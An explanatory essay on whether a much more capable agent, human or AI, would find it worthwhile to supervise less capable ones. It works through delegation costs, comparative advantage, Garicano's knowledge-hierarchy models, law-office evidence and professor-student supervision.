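# Would a much more capable agent find it worthwhile to supervise less capable ones?

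## What delegation saves and what it costs

An agent that delegates a task no longer has to do it, but it has to explain what it wants, answer questions, check the results and fix any mistakes. The *supervisor* is the agent that hands out and checks the work, and the *subordinate* is the agent that does it. Supervisors are often better than their subordinates at the subordinates' own jobs, and the *capability gap* is the size of that lead, in speed or quality. A modest gap doesn't prevent delegation. Senior lawyers, master carpenters and professors all spend part of the week supervising people whose work they could do faster themselves. It is much less clear whether an agent hundreds of times more capable than its subordinates would still find supervising them worth the time.

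Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, face this question when they debate whether a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at everything) would keep people employed. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks it might. Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. The question also arises in training schemes where an overseer stronger than the learner judges the learner's work, because the overseer's time has other uses. Engineers already face it when one AI system manages others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes orchestrating agents that split up a job and pass the parts to subagents.

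### Comparative advantage

The standard case for delegating to someone less capable is two centuries old. In a footnote, the economist David Ricardo imagined two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth at hats and by more at shoes. Both men gain if the better one sticks to shoes and leaves the hats to the other.

Textbooks now use the example of a lawyer and a secretary. In *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, Mary earns $500 an hour from her legal practice and types 100 words a minute without error. Her secretary, Martha, types 40 words a minute, earns $10 an hour and cannot practise law. The practice has 19,200 words to type each day. Martha can type them in eight hours for $80. Mary would need only 3.2 hours, but she could earn $1,600 as a lawyer in that time. Dismissing Martha would therefore cost Mary $1,520 a day.

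Mary has an *absolute advantage* at typing, meaning that she can do it with fewer resources, in this case less time. But who should type depends on *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the same time. Martha has the *comparative advantage* at typing because her opportunity cost is lower, even though she is the worse typist. Mary types two and a half times as fast, but her hour is worth fifty times as much, so a page costs twenty times as much when she types it.

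Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* concludes that everyone has a comparative advantage at something, so everyone can gain from trade. The argument requires one party's productivity advantage to be larger for some goods than for others. James Mill, whose 1821 exposition Econlib reprints, supposed that a given amount of either cloth or corn took 100 days' labour in Poland and 150 in England. Poland would gain nothing by importing either one, and would also have to pay for transport. If the corn took England 200 days instead, Poland would gain by growing corn and buying English cloth.

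Mill's remark about carriage matters more than it looks because it also applies to delegation. Somebody has to pay to move goods between traders, and a supervisor similarly has to spend time giving instructions and handling the results.

### The cost that the lawyer's sum leaves out

Mary's $1,520 gain doesn't account for the time she would spend supervising Martha. In the textbook she never dictates a letter, explains an abbreviation or reads a typed page. If she proofreads the day's typing at 200 words a minute, that takes 96 minutes and costs her $800 of legal work, more than half the gain. She still comes out ahead, and could spend about three hours a day on Martha before the arrangement lost money. The textbook conclusion holds here because the gain is so large, but it may not hold in other cases.

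Supervision takes time in two main ways, *explanation* and *oversight*. Explanation means specifying a task and teaching the subordinate to do it. In *Management as AI superpower*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, lists what a good brief contains: the purpose of the work, the limits of the subordinate's authority, what a finished result looks like, which interim outputs to send back, and what to check before declaring the job done. Software requirements, film shot lists and the Marines' five-paragraph orders all do this job. Oversight means checking the work, and the time it takes varies a great deal with the kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and code, which a machine can often verify, with open-ended research, where checking takes expensive labour.

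### The delegation condition

An inequality combines these factors with the subordinate's pay. Let *t* be the time the supervisor would need to do the task alone, *e* the time spent explaining it, and *r* the time spent checking the result. Let *p* be the chance that the work is good, *c* the subordinate's pay for the task, and *w* the value of an hour of the supervisor's time. Dividing *c* by *w* converts the pay into hours of the supervisor's time, so it can be compared with *t*, *e* and *r*.

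Assume for now that the supervisor catches every failure and redoes the task. Doing it alone takes *t*. Delegating takes *e + r + c/w* every time, plus another *t* whenever the work is bad, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Delegation is cheaper when

*e + r + c/w* + (1 − *p*)*t* < *t*,

and taking (1 − *p*)*t* from both sides leaves the *delegation condition*:

*e + r + c/w* < *p* × *t*.

The left side is what the supervisor spends on every delegated task. The right side is the time saved, discounted for the tasks the supervisor ends up doing anyway. The subordinate's speed enters only through pay, which is right as long as the supervisor has other valuable work to do in the meantime. A supervisor who just waits has to add the waiting time to the left side, and one with nothing else to do has a *w* near zero, so delegating isn't worth even a small wage.

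*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, uses nearly the same formula for experts who hand work to an AI model. The experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times faster than the experts could, but they preferred its work to a human professional's only 12.5 per cent of the time. Trying the model first therefore took about 110 minutes and saved an average of about 50, so an expert who did this and then redid the failures would have finished later than one who ignored the model. GPT-5 was slower, at 90 times expert speed, but won 39 per cent of the comparisons, which made the whole job 1.12 times faster. Success rates have risen since, and Mollick reports that GPT-5.2 tied or beat the experts 72 per cent of the time. The older figures still show that a subordinate's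 speed matters little when the supervisor has to read everything.

A supervisor can also send bad work back instead of redoing it. If every attempt has the same chance of success *p* and the same *e*, *r* and *c/w*, a good result takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and delegation is worthwhile when (*e + r + c/w*)/*p* is less than *t*. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, so sending work back doesn't change whether delegation is worthwhile, but it does increase the gain or loss. In *GDPval*'s estimates, repeated attempts raise the gain from 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 and lower it from 0.87 to 0.46 times for GPT-4o.

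The terms also depend on one another. Patwardhan and colleagues' formula has no explanation term, because the benchmark supplies a full brief. When the researchers cut the briefs to 42 per cent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. A supervisor can reduce *e* by explaining less, but this also lowers *p*, which offsets some of the saving.

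### A lawyer who becomes ten times faster

In an illustrative case, a lawyer whose time is worth $500 an hour has a task that would take her 60 minutes. An assistant would do it for $75, which equals 9 minutes of her time, and would get it right nine times in ten. She would spend 5 minutes explaining the task and another 5 checking the result. Delegating therefore takes the equivalent of 19 minutes of her time and saves 54 on average, so it is clearly worthwhile.

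If she were ten times faster at both this work and her legal practice, the job would take her 6 minutes and her hour would be worth $5,000. The assistant's pay would shrink to 0.9 minutes of her time, but explaining and checking would still take 10 minutes, and the saving would drop to 5.4. Counting the pay, delegation would take twice as much of her time as it saved. Even an assistant who worked for free and never made a mistake would take up 10 minutes of her time to save her 6.

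| Case | Explaining and checking | Pay, in her minutes | Total cost | Time saved | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 9 | 19 | 54 | Yes |
| Her hour is ten times dearer, but she is no faster at this task | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 54 | Yes |
| She is ten times faster and her hour is ten times dearer | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 5.4 | No |
| The same, and she explains and checks ten times faster too | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.4 | Yes |

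The middle two rows separate two effects that the word "capable" can cover. A supervisor has more reason to delegate when their time becomes more valuable elsewhere, which is the whole textbook argument. They have less reason when they get faster at the subordinate's own task, because delegating it saves less time. When a general rise in ability does both, the wage and the saving shrink in proportion, so whether delegation is worthwhile depends on the cost of supervision.

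How far can the lawyer's speed outrun her supervision? Suppose that she becomes *k* times faster at the work, with an hour *k* times dearer, and *j* times faster at explaining and checking. Put those changes into the delegation condition, multiply through by *k*, and it becomes

(*k/j*)(*e + r*) + *c/w* < *p* × *t*,

with the original values of all the other letters. In her case *k/j* has to stay below 4.5. She may become a thousand times faster and still employ the assistant, provided that she explains and checks at least some 220 times faster as well.

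Lijo (2026) also points out, in *Counting the Bandages*, that the time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the speedup from delegation, however good and quick the subordinate is. This is Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole. The maximum speedup is about 3.6 times for GPT-5 on *GDPval*, six times for the original lawyer, and 0.6 times for the faster lawyer, who would lose time by delegating.

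### Do explaining and checking speed up as much as doing?

Expertise helps with supervision. Mollick observes that experts know what instructions to give and see sooner when something has gone wrong. A fast supervisor can also write a brief quickly and do other things while the subordinate reads it, so the subordinate's slow reading need not delay the supervisor's other work. Where checking a result means working it out again, checking speeds up exactly as much as doing, but a supervisor who has to redo the work to check it saves nothing by delegating, however fast it is.

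Conversation is harder to speed up, because part of it runs at the subordinate's pace when the subordinate asks questions or needs a misunderstanding corrected. The gap in ability can also make explanations worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation for a difference in skill and standing steep enough to hinder communication. The more experienced party assumes the other knows more than they do and explains too little, and the less experienced one hesitates to object. In either case, *p* falls unless *e* rises.

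Checking may also be hard to speed up because somebody has to look at all of the work. Lijo ran a small comparison with two Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weaker of the two, drafted 20 short financial briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked them against company filings. Sonnet was told nothing about Haiku's record, and it checked every line of every draft and found nothing to correct. Sonnet working alone made no errors either. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took more than three times as long. This is the faster lawyer's problem in an actual system, though the task was small and the gap between the models modest, so the result does not settle much about larger jobs.

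A very fast supervisor should look for larger jobs to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues describe a *complexity floor*, below which the overhead of delegating exceeds the value of the task and direct execution is better. In the lawyer's case, suppose the assistant's pay grows with the size of the task while explaining and checking still take 10 minutes. Delegation is then worthwhile for any task that would take her more than about 13 minutes. That threshold stays the same when she becomes ten times faster, but she can do ten times as much work in that time, so she should keep everything that would once have taken her up to two and a quarter hours. She can still use an assistant if she can find someone to trust with a half-day's work and only 10 minutes of supervision. Bigger tasks usually need longer briefs and longer checks, so such people may be scarce.

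### Repetition, unnoticed errors and replacement

The condition treats every task as new, but a supervisor can often explain something once and benefit many times. If teaching takes a one-off time *E* and the subordinate then does *n* tasks, *e* becomes *E/n* plus the time for any fresh instruction each task needs. This makes even long training worthwhile for the original lawyer. Each task saves her a net 40 minutes before counting explanation, so she recovers a 40-hour week of teaching after 60 tasks. The faster lawyer benefits less. Even if she spreads her explanation over so many tasks that the time per task is negligible, she still spends 5 minutes on checking and the equivalent of 0.9 minutes on pay to save 5.4 minutes. She has to check each new piece of work, unless practice makes the subordinate reliable enough for her to check less.

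Checking less lets errors through, and the condition so far has assumed that none get through. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption. In their model the chance of catching an error rises with the effort spent on checking, at a diminishing rate, and the worker redoes only the failures that checking brings to light. The same change is easy to make here. Let *d* be the share of failures that the supervisor catches and *h* the time it eventually costs to deal with one that slips through. The left side of the condition then gains a term:

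*e + r + c/w* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*h* − *t*) < *p* × *t*.

If the original lawyer catches four failures in five and loses ten hours to each one she misses, the new term adds 10.8 minutes. Delegation still saves time, taking about 30 minutes rather than 54. It stops saving time once a missed failure loses her more than about 30 hours, which is plausible for a contract or a court filing. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in someone's skill at checking can change their best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it, or from checked delegation to unchecked.

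How much a sensible supervisor should check depends only weakly on how often the subordinate errs. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are faulty. While the error rate stays above that threshold, a tenfold fall saves only 11.5 minutes of checking per task. To confirm that the rate has fallen below the threshold, the supervisor has to check about 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. Trusting a subordinate too early lets errors through. When Lijo told Sonnet that 3 per cent of the drafts were wrong, although he had planted errors in 30 per cent, wrong figures got through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

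Finally, the supervisor may have a third option, *replacement*, which means using a machine, a copy of itself or a purpose-built agent instead of the subordinate. Delegating a task to the assistant takes the equivalent of 25 minutes of the original lawyer's time, including redoing the one task in ten that the assistant fails, compared with 60 minutes if she does it herself. Suppose that software fails equally often and needs as much checking, but takes only 2 minutes to instruct and charges $25 per task. Using it takes the equivalent of 16 minutes, so the assistant loses the job despite still meeting the delegation condition. Comparative advantage doesn't protect the assistant here, because the lawyer is now choosing between two subordinates and the opportunity cost of doing the work herself no longer enters the comparison.

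A copy of the supervisor would be even harder for a less capable agent to compete with, since it would already know what the supervisor wants and would need little explanation. Running the copy would take computing power, though. An Econlib essay on AI and weaving apprentices treats computing power as the scarce resource for AI, as time is for people, and predicts that demand will keep it scarce. The essay also describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. In that model, cheaper computing lowers the most a supervisor would pay a person, however valuable the supervisor's own time becomes.

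## Firms in which experts handle only the hard cases

The lawyer worked with one assistant and spent time on every task she handed over. Larger firms often organise work so that experts never see most of it. Hospital residents read routine X-rays themselves and call an experienced radiologist only for the difficult ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in the business magazine *System* in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Economists call this *management by exception*. Experts then spend time on subordinates only when they get stuck, so one expert can serve many people.

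The economist Luis Garicano built the standard model of firms in which experts handle only the hard cases. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), he explains that a hierarchy makes sense when it is difficult to match problems with the people who can solve them.

### Who should learn what

Each production worker in the model faces one problem per period and produces one unit of output if somebody solves it. Garicano orders the problems from most common to rarest. Everybody is equally able at first and can learn to solve any problem, but a rare one takes as much effort to learn as a common one. A worker who is stuck can ask a colleague. Each question takes up a share *h*, the *helping cost*, of the colleague's time for the period, even if the colleague doesn't know the answer.

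Nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a given problem, so a clerk can't send each one straight to the right specialist. Somebody has to try each problem first, and the firm has to decide who.

An illustrative office has eleven people. Common problems make up 80 per cent of the work, and learning to solve them reduces each person's output by 0.1 units per period. Rare problems make up the other 20 per cent but come in many more kinds, so learning to solve them reduces output by 0.3 units. Answering a question takes half as long as doing a piece of work, so *h* is 0.5.

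| Arrangement | Output | Cost of learning | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns everything | 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Everyone learns only the common problems, and nobody asks | 8.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Ten workers learn the common problems, and one expert learns the rare ones | 10 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| About eight workers learn the rare problems, and about three experts learn the common ones | 7.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

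The office does best with ten workers and one expert who handles rare problems. The workers get stuck on a fifth of their work and bring the expert two questions per period. Answering them takes all of the expert's time.

Garicano shows that in the best organisation each person either produces or answers questions, but not both. Rare knowledge is costly, and a producer would need it for only one problem in five, while an expert who only answers questions uses it all the time.

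Production workers learn the common problems so that they ask the experts fewer questions. If they learned the rare ones instead, they would be stuck four times out of five, and each expert could serve only two and a half workers. The office would then do worse than if nobody asked for help.

The firm also ends up shaped like a pyramid. It needs fewer experts than workers because experts handle only the problems workers can't solve, and answering a question takes less time than doing a piece of work. A still smaller layer above the experts can specialise in any problems too rare for them to learn.

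When technology makes it easier to ask for help, workers learn less and refer more problems upward. When it makes learning easier, for instance through better databases, they learn more and solve more problems themselves. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) find that these two kinds of progress also have opposite effects on wage inequality.

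A firm like this saves a good deal of explanation, because the expert can tell a worker what to do in one case without having to teach the worker to handle the next one. The economist Harold Demsetz summarized the idea as "Direction substitutes for education", a line quoted in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014).

### When the expert is simply better

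In Garicano's original model, people become experts by learning different things than the workers do. A more useful model for studying a capability gap would fix people's abilities and let the expert know everything the workers know and more. *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2004) uses such a model, with firms of at most two layers.

Suppose that a worker can solve a share *z* of all problems and the expert a larger share *s*. A worker gets stuck with probability 1 − *z*, and so takes up *h*(1 − *z*) of the expert's time on average. An expert with one unit of time can therefore serve

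*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. This number is the *span of control*. The expert's help raises each worker's output from *z* to *s*. If the expert pays workers what they would have produced alone, which is *z* each, she keeps *s* − *z* per worker, or in total

(*s* − *z*)/(*h*(1 − *z*)).

Suppose an expert can solve 90 per cent of problems, workers can solve half, and helping with a problem takes 0.2 units of the expert's time. Each worker then takes up a tenth of her time, so she can serve ten of them. Together the workers produce 9 units and receive 5 in wages, which leaves her with 4, compared with the 0.9 she would have produced alone.

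Even workers who can solve nothing by themselves are worth supervising in this model. The expert could serve five of them. Together they would produce 4.5 units, and she would keep all of it because they could have produced nothing alone. The workers contribute their time by doing the work around the problem, such as drafting the contract or handling the customer, while the expert supplies the answer.

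The expert gains from helping workers only if answering a question takes her less time than doing a piece of work herself. If both took the same time, *h* would be 1. She could serve two workers and would earn 0.8, less than the 0.9 she could produce alone. She would handle as many problems as before, but the workers would already have solved the easy ones, so she would solve 80 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent. When *h* is 1, helping earns less than working alone for any expert who can't solve everything and any workers who can solve something, because (*s* − *z*)/(1 − *z*) is then smaller than *s*.

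For the expert in the example, supervising is better than working alone as long as helping with a task takes less than about 89 per cent of the time needed to do it. The general limit is (*s* − *z*)/(*s*(1 − *z*)), which approaches 1 as the workers' ability falls and zero as they catch up with the expert. A wider gap in knowledge therefore makes supervision easier to justify here.

The rule about *h* = 1 has an exception when the subordinate is better than the supervisor at something. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) assumes that a referral takes as much time as a fresh attempt and lets people and machines have different strengths. Suppose that out of 100 problems, both can solve 20, only the person can solve 30, only the machine can solve 40, and neither can solve the last 10. The person working alone solves half. If the machine goes first, it leaves 40 problems, and the person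 can solve 30 of those, or 75 per cent, because the machine has removed many problems on which the person would have wasted time. Ide and Talamàs call this *screening*. They add that the pair may also solve some problems that neither could solve alone, if they can combine their knowledge. A supervisor who is better at everything gets neither benefit, and so gains only if helping takes less time than doing the work.

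### An expert who works ten times faster

In these models, ability is the share of problems someone can solve, which can't exceed 100 per cent. An expert who could solve everything would earn 1/*h* by supervising, or 5 in the example, compared with 1 by working alone. So within these models, even a perfect expert has no reason to stop supervising. The models don't account for someone who works much faster than everyone else.

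The following extension, which adds speed, is illustrative and isn't part of the published models. Suppose the expert becomes ten times faster at doing the work but still takes as long as before to answer a question. She would now produce 9 alone, while her ten workers still bring her only 4, so she stops supervising. If she also becomes ten times faster at helping, *h* falls to 0.02 and she can serve 100 workers, who bring her 40, so she continues supervising.

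| Expert | Workers served | Earnings from supervising | Earnings alone | Supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Helping takes as long as doing | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| Ten times faster at doing only | 10 | 4 | 9 | No |
| Ten times faster at doing and helping | 100 | 40 | 9 | Yes |

Supervising remains worthwhile as long as the expert's speed-up in doing the work herself is less than about 4.4 times her speed-up in helping others, a limit close to the lawyer's. But a faster helper needs more workers to fill her time. An expert who answered questions a hundred times faster would need 1,000 workers, and the formula holds only if she can find them.

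### Why the best experts get better workers

Under the simple pay rule, the expert would earn most from the least able workers. With *h* at 0.2, she would make 4.5 from workers who can solve none of the problems, 4 from those who can solve half, and 2.5 from those who can solve 80 per cent. Better workers ask fewer questions, but they cost more and have less to gain from her help.

Actual wages can't follow that rule, because every expert would then want the same cheap workers. Competition between firms raises pay until workers of different abilities are all worth hiring, so nearly all workers earn more than they would alone. The expert in the example could therefore earn at most 4 units, and in a competitive market she would have to share some of the gain.

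At market wages, the most able experts end up with the more able workers. Suppose that one expert can solve 90 per cent of problems and another 80 per cent, again with *h* at 0.2. Twenty workers can solve 75 per cent and ten can solve half, and either group would take up exactly one expert's time. The two teams produce 26 units in total (18 and 8) if the better expert takes the larger, abler group, and 25 if the experts swap. The better expert's extra knowledge is worth more when it raises the output of twenty people instead of ten, and a team of that size is possible only if its members rarely need help. The better expert can therefore outbid the other for the abler workers.

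A fall in the helping cost strengthens the position of the top experts. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg calculated what would happen if *h* fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in an economy where hard problems are rarer than easy ones. The largest team grew to 28 employees. The ratio of the best-paid manager's earnings to the worst-paid manager's rose from 1.25 to 5.04. Among workers the same ratio fell from 3.13 to 1.23, because a worker's knowledge is valuable mainly for saving the expert's time, and experts now had more time to spare. In a later survey, they call this the "shadow of superstars". Better communication lets top experts hire many people who know little, and this hurts the good workers who used to be the only ones working with those experts.

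### What supervision adds in law offices

Law firms are a good test of these ideas because partners could do the work they hand to associates. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used the 1992 US Census of Services, which recorded revenue, payroll and the numbers of partners and associates. Their main sample covers 9,283 law offices.

Nobody can observe what the same lawyers would have produced without associates, so Garicano and Hubbard inferred it from hiring. If partners hire until the next associate costs as much as he or she brings in, that associate's cost is a measure of the benefit. On average the cost was at least $139,000 a year, including support staff and overheads. Garicano and Hubbard compared this cost with revenue per lawyer, excluding expenses billed on to clients, to work out how much productive time is lost to coordination.

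They estimate that, in a general practice with one partner, hiring a first associate lets the office apply the partner's knowledge for 64 per cent more time. Without coordination losses, the increase would be 100 per cent. The losses were larger for lawyers who represent plaintiffs in negligence cases and smaller for specialists in corporate law.

To measure what the division of labour adds, Garicano and Hubbard compared actual law offices with hypothetical ones that had the same lawyers and clients, but where partners and associates each handled a representative share of the cases and never collaborated. Average revenue per lawyer was $227,000 in the actual offices and would have been at most $175,000 in the hypothetical ones, so hierarchy raised output by at least 30 per cent. Weighted by the number of lawyers, the median office gained 26 per cent, and one at the 90th percentile gained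 58 per cent. With no coordination costs, revenue per lawyer would have reached about $280,000, so the lawyers obtained roughly half of the possible gain.

The 30 per cent estimate is a lower bound because the method probably understates what another associate costs. When Garicano and Hubbard multiplied the least certain part of that cost by ten, the estimate rose only to 40 per cent. The bigger weakness is the comparison with a hypothetical legal ban on hierarchies. Under such a ban, clients would take more care to bring easy cases to junior lawyers and hard ones to senior lawyers, which would recover some of the lost output. The estimate also assumes that partners choose the number of associates that earns them the most.

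Other findings fit the theory. In the same data, offices with more associates per partner paid partners and associates better, after Garicano and Hubbard allowed for legal field and the size of the local market. The best partners therefore seem to have more associates and better ones. In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Hubbard (2004) also found more associates per partner in larger markets, where lawyers specialise more. A specialist in a large city can find enough hard cases in a narrow field to fill the day, and this is what makes the expert's position worthwhile in Garicano's model. In *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, Garicano and Hubbard report that coordination costs fell steadily from 1977 to 1992. A first associate leveraged a partner's skill by about 30 per cent more at the end of that period than at the start.

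Legal teams are still very small compared with those in the worked example. The average partner had 0.6 associates, and of the partners who had any associates, fewer than half worked in offices with more than one per partner. In an earlier version of the study, *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2007) called the effect of hierarchy "substantial but not dramatic" because lawyers' problems are diverse and their solutions customised. Somebody has to spend time on each case, and explaining an unusual one to a colleague takes a while. Garicano and Hubbard expected larger effects in industries where top managers control enormous organisations.

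### AI agents as workers and as experts

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to these all-human firms. The agents can either do production work or answer questions. They all know the same amount, and each needs one unit of computing power, or *compute*. An agent that can solve half of all problems is a perfect substitute for a person who can solve half.

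The main results depend on how much compute there is. Ide and Talamàs assume there is enough to run more agents than people have time to work with, so some agents must work alone. Firms can rent these agents for the value of what they produce alone, and competition brings the rent of every other agent to the same level. People's time is the scarce resource, so people receive all of the gain from mixed teams.

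This makes the simple pay rule exact for a human expert who supervises agents. If agents can solve a share *a* of problems, the expert earns (*s* − *a*)/(*h*(1 − *a*)). With the earlier numbers, an expert who can solve 90 per cent of problems earns 4 when agents can solve half of them and 2.5 when agents can solve 80 per cent. Once agents can solve more than about 88 per cent, the expert would earn more working alone.

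The same reasoning applies when the AI is the more capable party. Suppose that agents can solve 90 per cent of problems, people can solve half, and *h* is 0.2. An agent that answers questions for ten people gives up the 0.9 units it could have produced alone, but with its help the ten people produce 9. After the firm pays the agent's rent, 8.1 units are left, and competition between firms passes these on to the workers, who each earn 0.81, compared with 0.5 alone. So in the model it can be worthwhile for a more capable AI to supervise people, and the people can gain from it.

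Ide and Talamàs distinguish *basic* AI, which has the knowledge of people who did routine work before it arrived, from *advanced* AI, which has the knowledge of people who were experts. Basic AI moves some routine workers into answering questions, and the best experts switch to supervising AI agents. The remaining routine workers then rely on less able experts, so their productivity falls. Advanced AI moves the weakest experts back into routine work and gives the least knowledgeable workers access to cheap expert help. Total labour income rises in both cases, but people whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose. As long as AI can't solve every problem and helping takes little enough time for everyone to work in teams, the most knowledgeable people gain. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

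The results change if AI can only give advice. Some compute then stands idle, so its price falls to zero, and the worker in the example would keep the full 0.9. Total output is lower, however, because idle compute produces nothing. Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to reconcile two sets of findings. In most experiments with AI assistants, less skilled people benefit most, while job advertisements after the launch of ChatGPT shifted away from entry-level office roles and towards senior ones. The advertisements are weak evidence because the labour market was also changing in other ways.

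Compute in this model is "abundant" only relative to people. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more work than people and AI agents can do together, so an extra worker is always useful. In an extension, they drop that assumption and find that when compute exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems that AI can't solve.

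The treatment of speed matters just as much. Ide and Talamàs justify assuming abundant compute by noting that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. In their model, though, this speed only means that there are more agents, and each one still needs the same fraction *h* of its time to answer a question. The AI therefore has the same speed advantage in helping people as in doing the work itself. Suppose instead, going beyond their paper, that an agent works ten times faster than a person but takes as long as a human expert to answer a person's question. It could produce 9 units alone, the same as the combined output of the ten people it might supervise. Supervising them would leave nothing for their wages, so they would do better on their own.

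### Incentives, errors and replacement

Workers in all of these models try their best on every problem and ask for help only when they need it. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe two largely separate lines of research on organisations. One is about how to motivate people whose goals differ. The other, which includes Garicano's model, is about how people with a shared goal can coordinate when thinking and talking take time. Motivation can easily affect the span of control. If the ten workers in the example passed on half of the problems they could have solved, they would ask for help with three quarters of their work instead of half. The expert could then serve fewer than seven of them, and her earnings would fall from 4 to about 2.7.

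*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models a hierarchy built around this difficulty. Senior agents report on their juniors, and these reports influence the juniors' pay. Working on a task makes an agent better at judging work on similar tasks, so the assignment of tasks also determines who can credibly check whom.

Workers in Garicano's model also always know when they have failed. Real subordinates sometimes hand in wrong answers with confidence, and to catch these an expert has to check finished work as well as answer questions. Suppose that checking takes a tenth of the expert's time per worker. Each worker then takes up 0.2 of her time instead of 0.1, so she can supervise five workers instead of ten and earns 2, which is still more than the 0.9 she would earn alone. An expert who is ten times faster at doing and helping but no faster at checking can supervise only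 nine workers. She earns about 3.6, compared with 9 alone, so she does better working alone unless she can trust her workers enough to check less.

Finally, Garicano's model of the firm has no machines that could replace workers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a condition, based on cost and risk, for assigning a task to an AI agent instead of a person, but it doesn't cover referring hard problems to experts. Ide and Talamàs include both referral and replacement. In their main model, people displaced by AI always find other work because there is more work than people and agents can do.

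In that model, a firm never puts copies of an AI on both levels, because the copy in charge couldn't solve any problem that the copies below it had failed to solve. It is more productive for the copies to work alone, and a copy should supervise people only if answering their questions adds more output than the copy could produce itself.

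## Professors and graduate students

Professors supervise students who at first take up more time than they save. Suppose a professor could do a new student's first project herself in 40 hours. Instead, she spends 30 hours explaining the background and meeting the student, then another 20 checking and rewriting, and the project has a three in four chance of producing something usable. The left side of the delegation condition is at least 50 hours, and the right side is 30, three quarters of the 40 hours. She would have finished sooner alone, but professors in this position regularly take students.

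If a professor has good reason to supervise a graduate student who slows her down, a far more capable agent might have good reason to supervise people. Whether this analogy holds depends on what the professor gets in return.

### Why professors take students anyway

A student who needed 50 hours of help with the first project might need only 10 with the fourth, so the professor's early loss resembles a firm's spending on an apprentice. The professor recovers that loss only if the student becomes useful before leaving. The capability gap usually narrows within a few years and sometimes reverses, since a student finishing a doctorate may know the thesis topic better than the adviser does.

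Students also contribute their own hours and ideas. Suppose a student works 1,800 hours a year and takes up 100 of the professor's. If the professor would do the same work three times as fast, the student's year replaces 600 of her hours, six times what she puts in. These hours matter most in laboratory subjects. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2017), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, contrast mathematics with chemistry, where large teams of graduate students do most of the research in their advisers' laboratories. A student's idea can be valuable however slowly the student works, if the professor wouldn't have had it herself.

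A university, a research funder or a foreign government often pays the student, so the pay term in the delegation condition is close to zero for the professor, even if it is large for whoever pays. In many sciences advisers also coauthor papers with their students, so the professor gets credit for work that the student may have mostly done.

Some professors would teach even if they got none of this back, because they want their students to learn. If the professor values a student's learning as much as *b* hours of her own time, the delegation condition becomes

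*e + r + c/w − b* < *p* × *t*.

If labour is free, the first project is worth supervising once *b* exceeds 20 hours. The professor still finishes later than she would have alone, but she has also done something else she wanted to do.

### Why experts explain badly

A professor further ahead of the student might have to spend more than the example's 30 hours on explanation. Psychologists have studied a related problem, called the *curse of knowledge* or the *curse of expertise*, in which people who know something find it hard to judge what others don't know.

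In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long a beginner would need to learn basic tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail. Experts underestimated the time, and according to OpenSesame, an online training company, the underestimate grew with expertise. The experts split the task into as many steps as beginners did, but misjudged how hard each step would be. Hinds asked them to remember their own early attempts, then gave them a list of common beginner problems, but neither improved their predictions.

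Other researchers have had more success with similar methods. Annie Murphy Paul, who writes about learning, describes a study led by Roger Buehler in which programmers who first recalled their own experience as learners better estimated how long a novice would take. She also cites work by Patrice Engle and J. Bradley Lumpkin in which experts became more realistic after listing the obstacles themselves. It is therefore unclear how hard the error is to correct.

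Hinds's experiment concerned predictions, and a professor who misjudges a student's difficulties can still find out by asking. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer later studied the teaching itself in *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001). They had beginners and relative experts make instructional videos about building a simple electronic circuit, then had novices learn from one group's videos. Erich Keil reports in *Expertise* (2022) that the experts made more abstract and advanced statements, while the beginners kept to simple, concrete ones, and that novices taught by beginners did better on the first attempt.

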